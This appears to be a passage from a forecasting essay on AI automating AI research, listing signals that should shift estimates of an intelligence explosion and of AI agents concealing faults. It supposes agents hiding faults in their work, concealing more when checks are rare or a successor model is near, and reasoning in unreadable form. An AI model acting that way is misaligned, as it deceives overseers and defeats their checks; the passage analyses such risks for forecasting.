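Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise their assumptions if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. Anthropic's own ratings put it well short of that threshold if AI has to lead the work, but far past it if AI only has to do large chunks of the work. The review also warns that more automation may only keep progress at its present pace. Forecasters therefore need to track what the research produces as well as how much of it AI does.

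These observations should shift the weights of the three worlds:

- Research speeds up with each new model by more than extra staff and chips can explain. This is the most direct evidence for an explosion.
- An AI trains a model with several billion parameters almost unaided. A participant in the interviews by Field and colleagues thought this would be meaningful even if the AI couldn't do it reliably.
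- AIs become good at judging which research ideas will work, including in fields they weren't trained on. Many participants expected this to be a difficult step.
- Companies keep their most advanced systems for their own research. This is weaker evidence, because they may also do so for safety or to save computing power.
- Much larger training runs stop improving AI's performance on unfamiliar problems. This should lower the weight of an explosion.

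Others should shift the probability of concealment within a world:

- Otherwise identical agents conceal more faults, or fewer, when their successor is due in two weeks instead of two years.
- Agents conceal more when they learn that people check one report in a thousand instead of one in ten. This would support a higher figure for the explosion.
- Audits of completed work find many more hidden faults than earlier tests predicted. This should raise the figure for the present world, and probably for the others.
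- Several generations of AI in a row report faults reliably in tests their developers never used for training. This should lower the figure for an explosion, where many generations follow one another.
- AIs stop reasoning in text that people can read. Clean test results then count for less, so the range of plausible figures should widen even if the best guess stays the same.

Some events affect both inputs. One professor told Field and colleagues that people would become the bottleneck in automated research and that companies would try to remove them. If a company did this by letting agents approve safety tests, its research could speed up while hidden faults became harder to discover. The forecaster should then raise the weight of an explosion and reconsider the 20 per cent.
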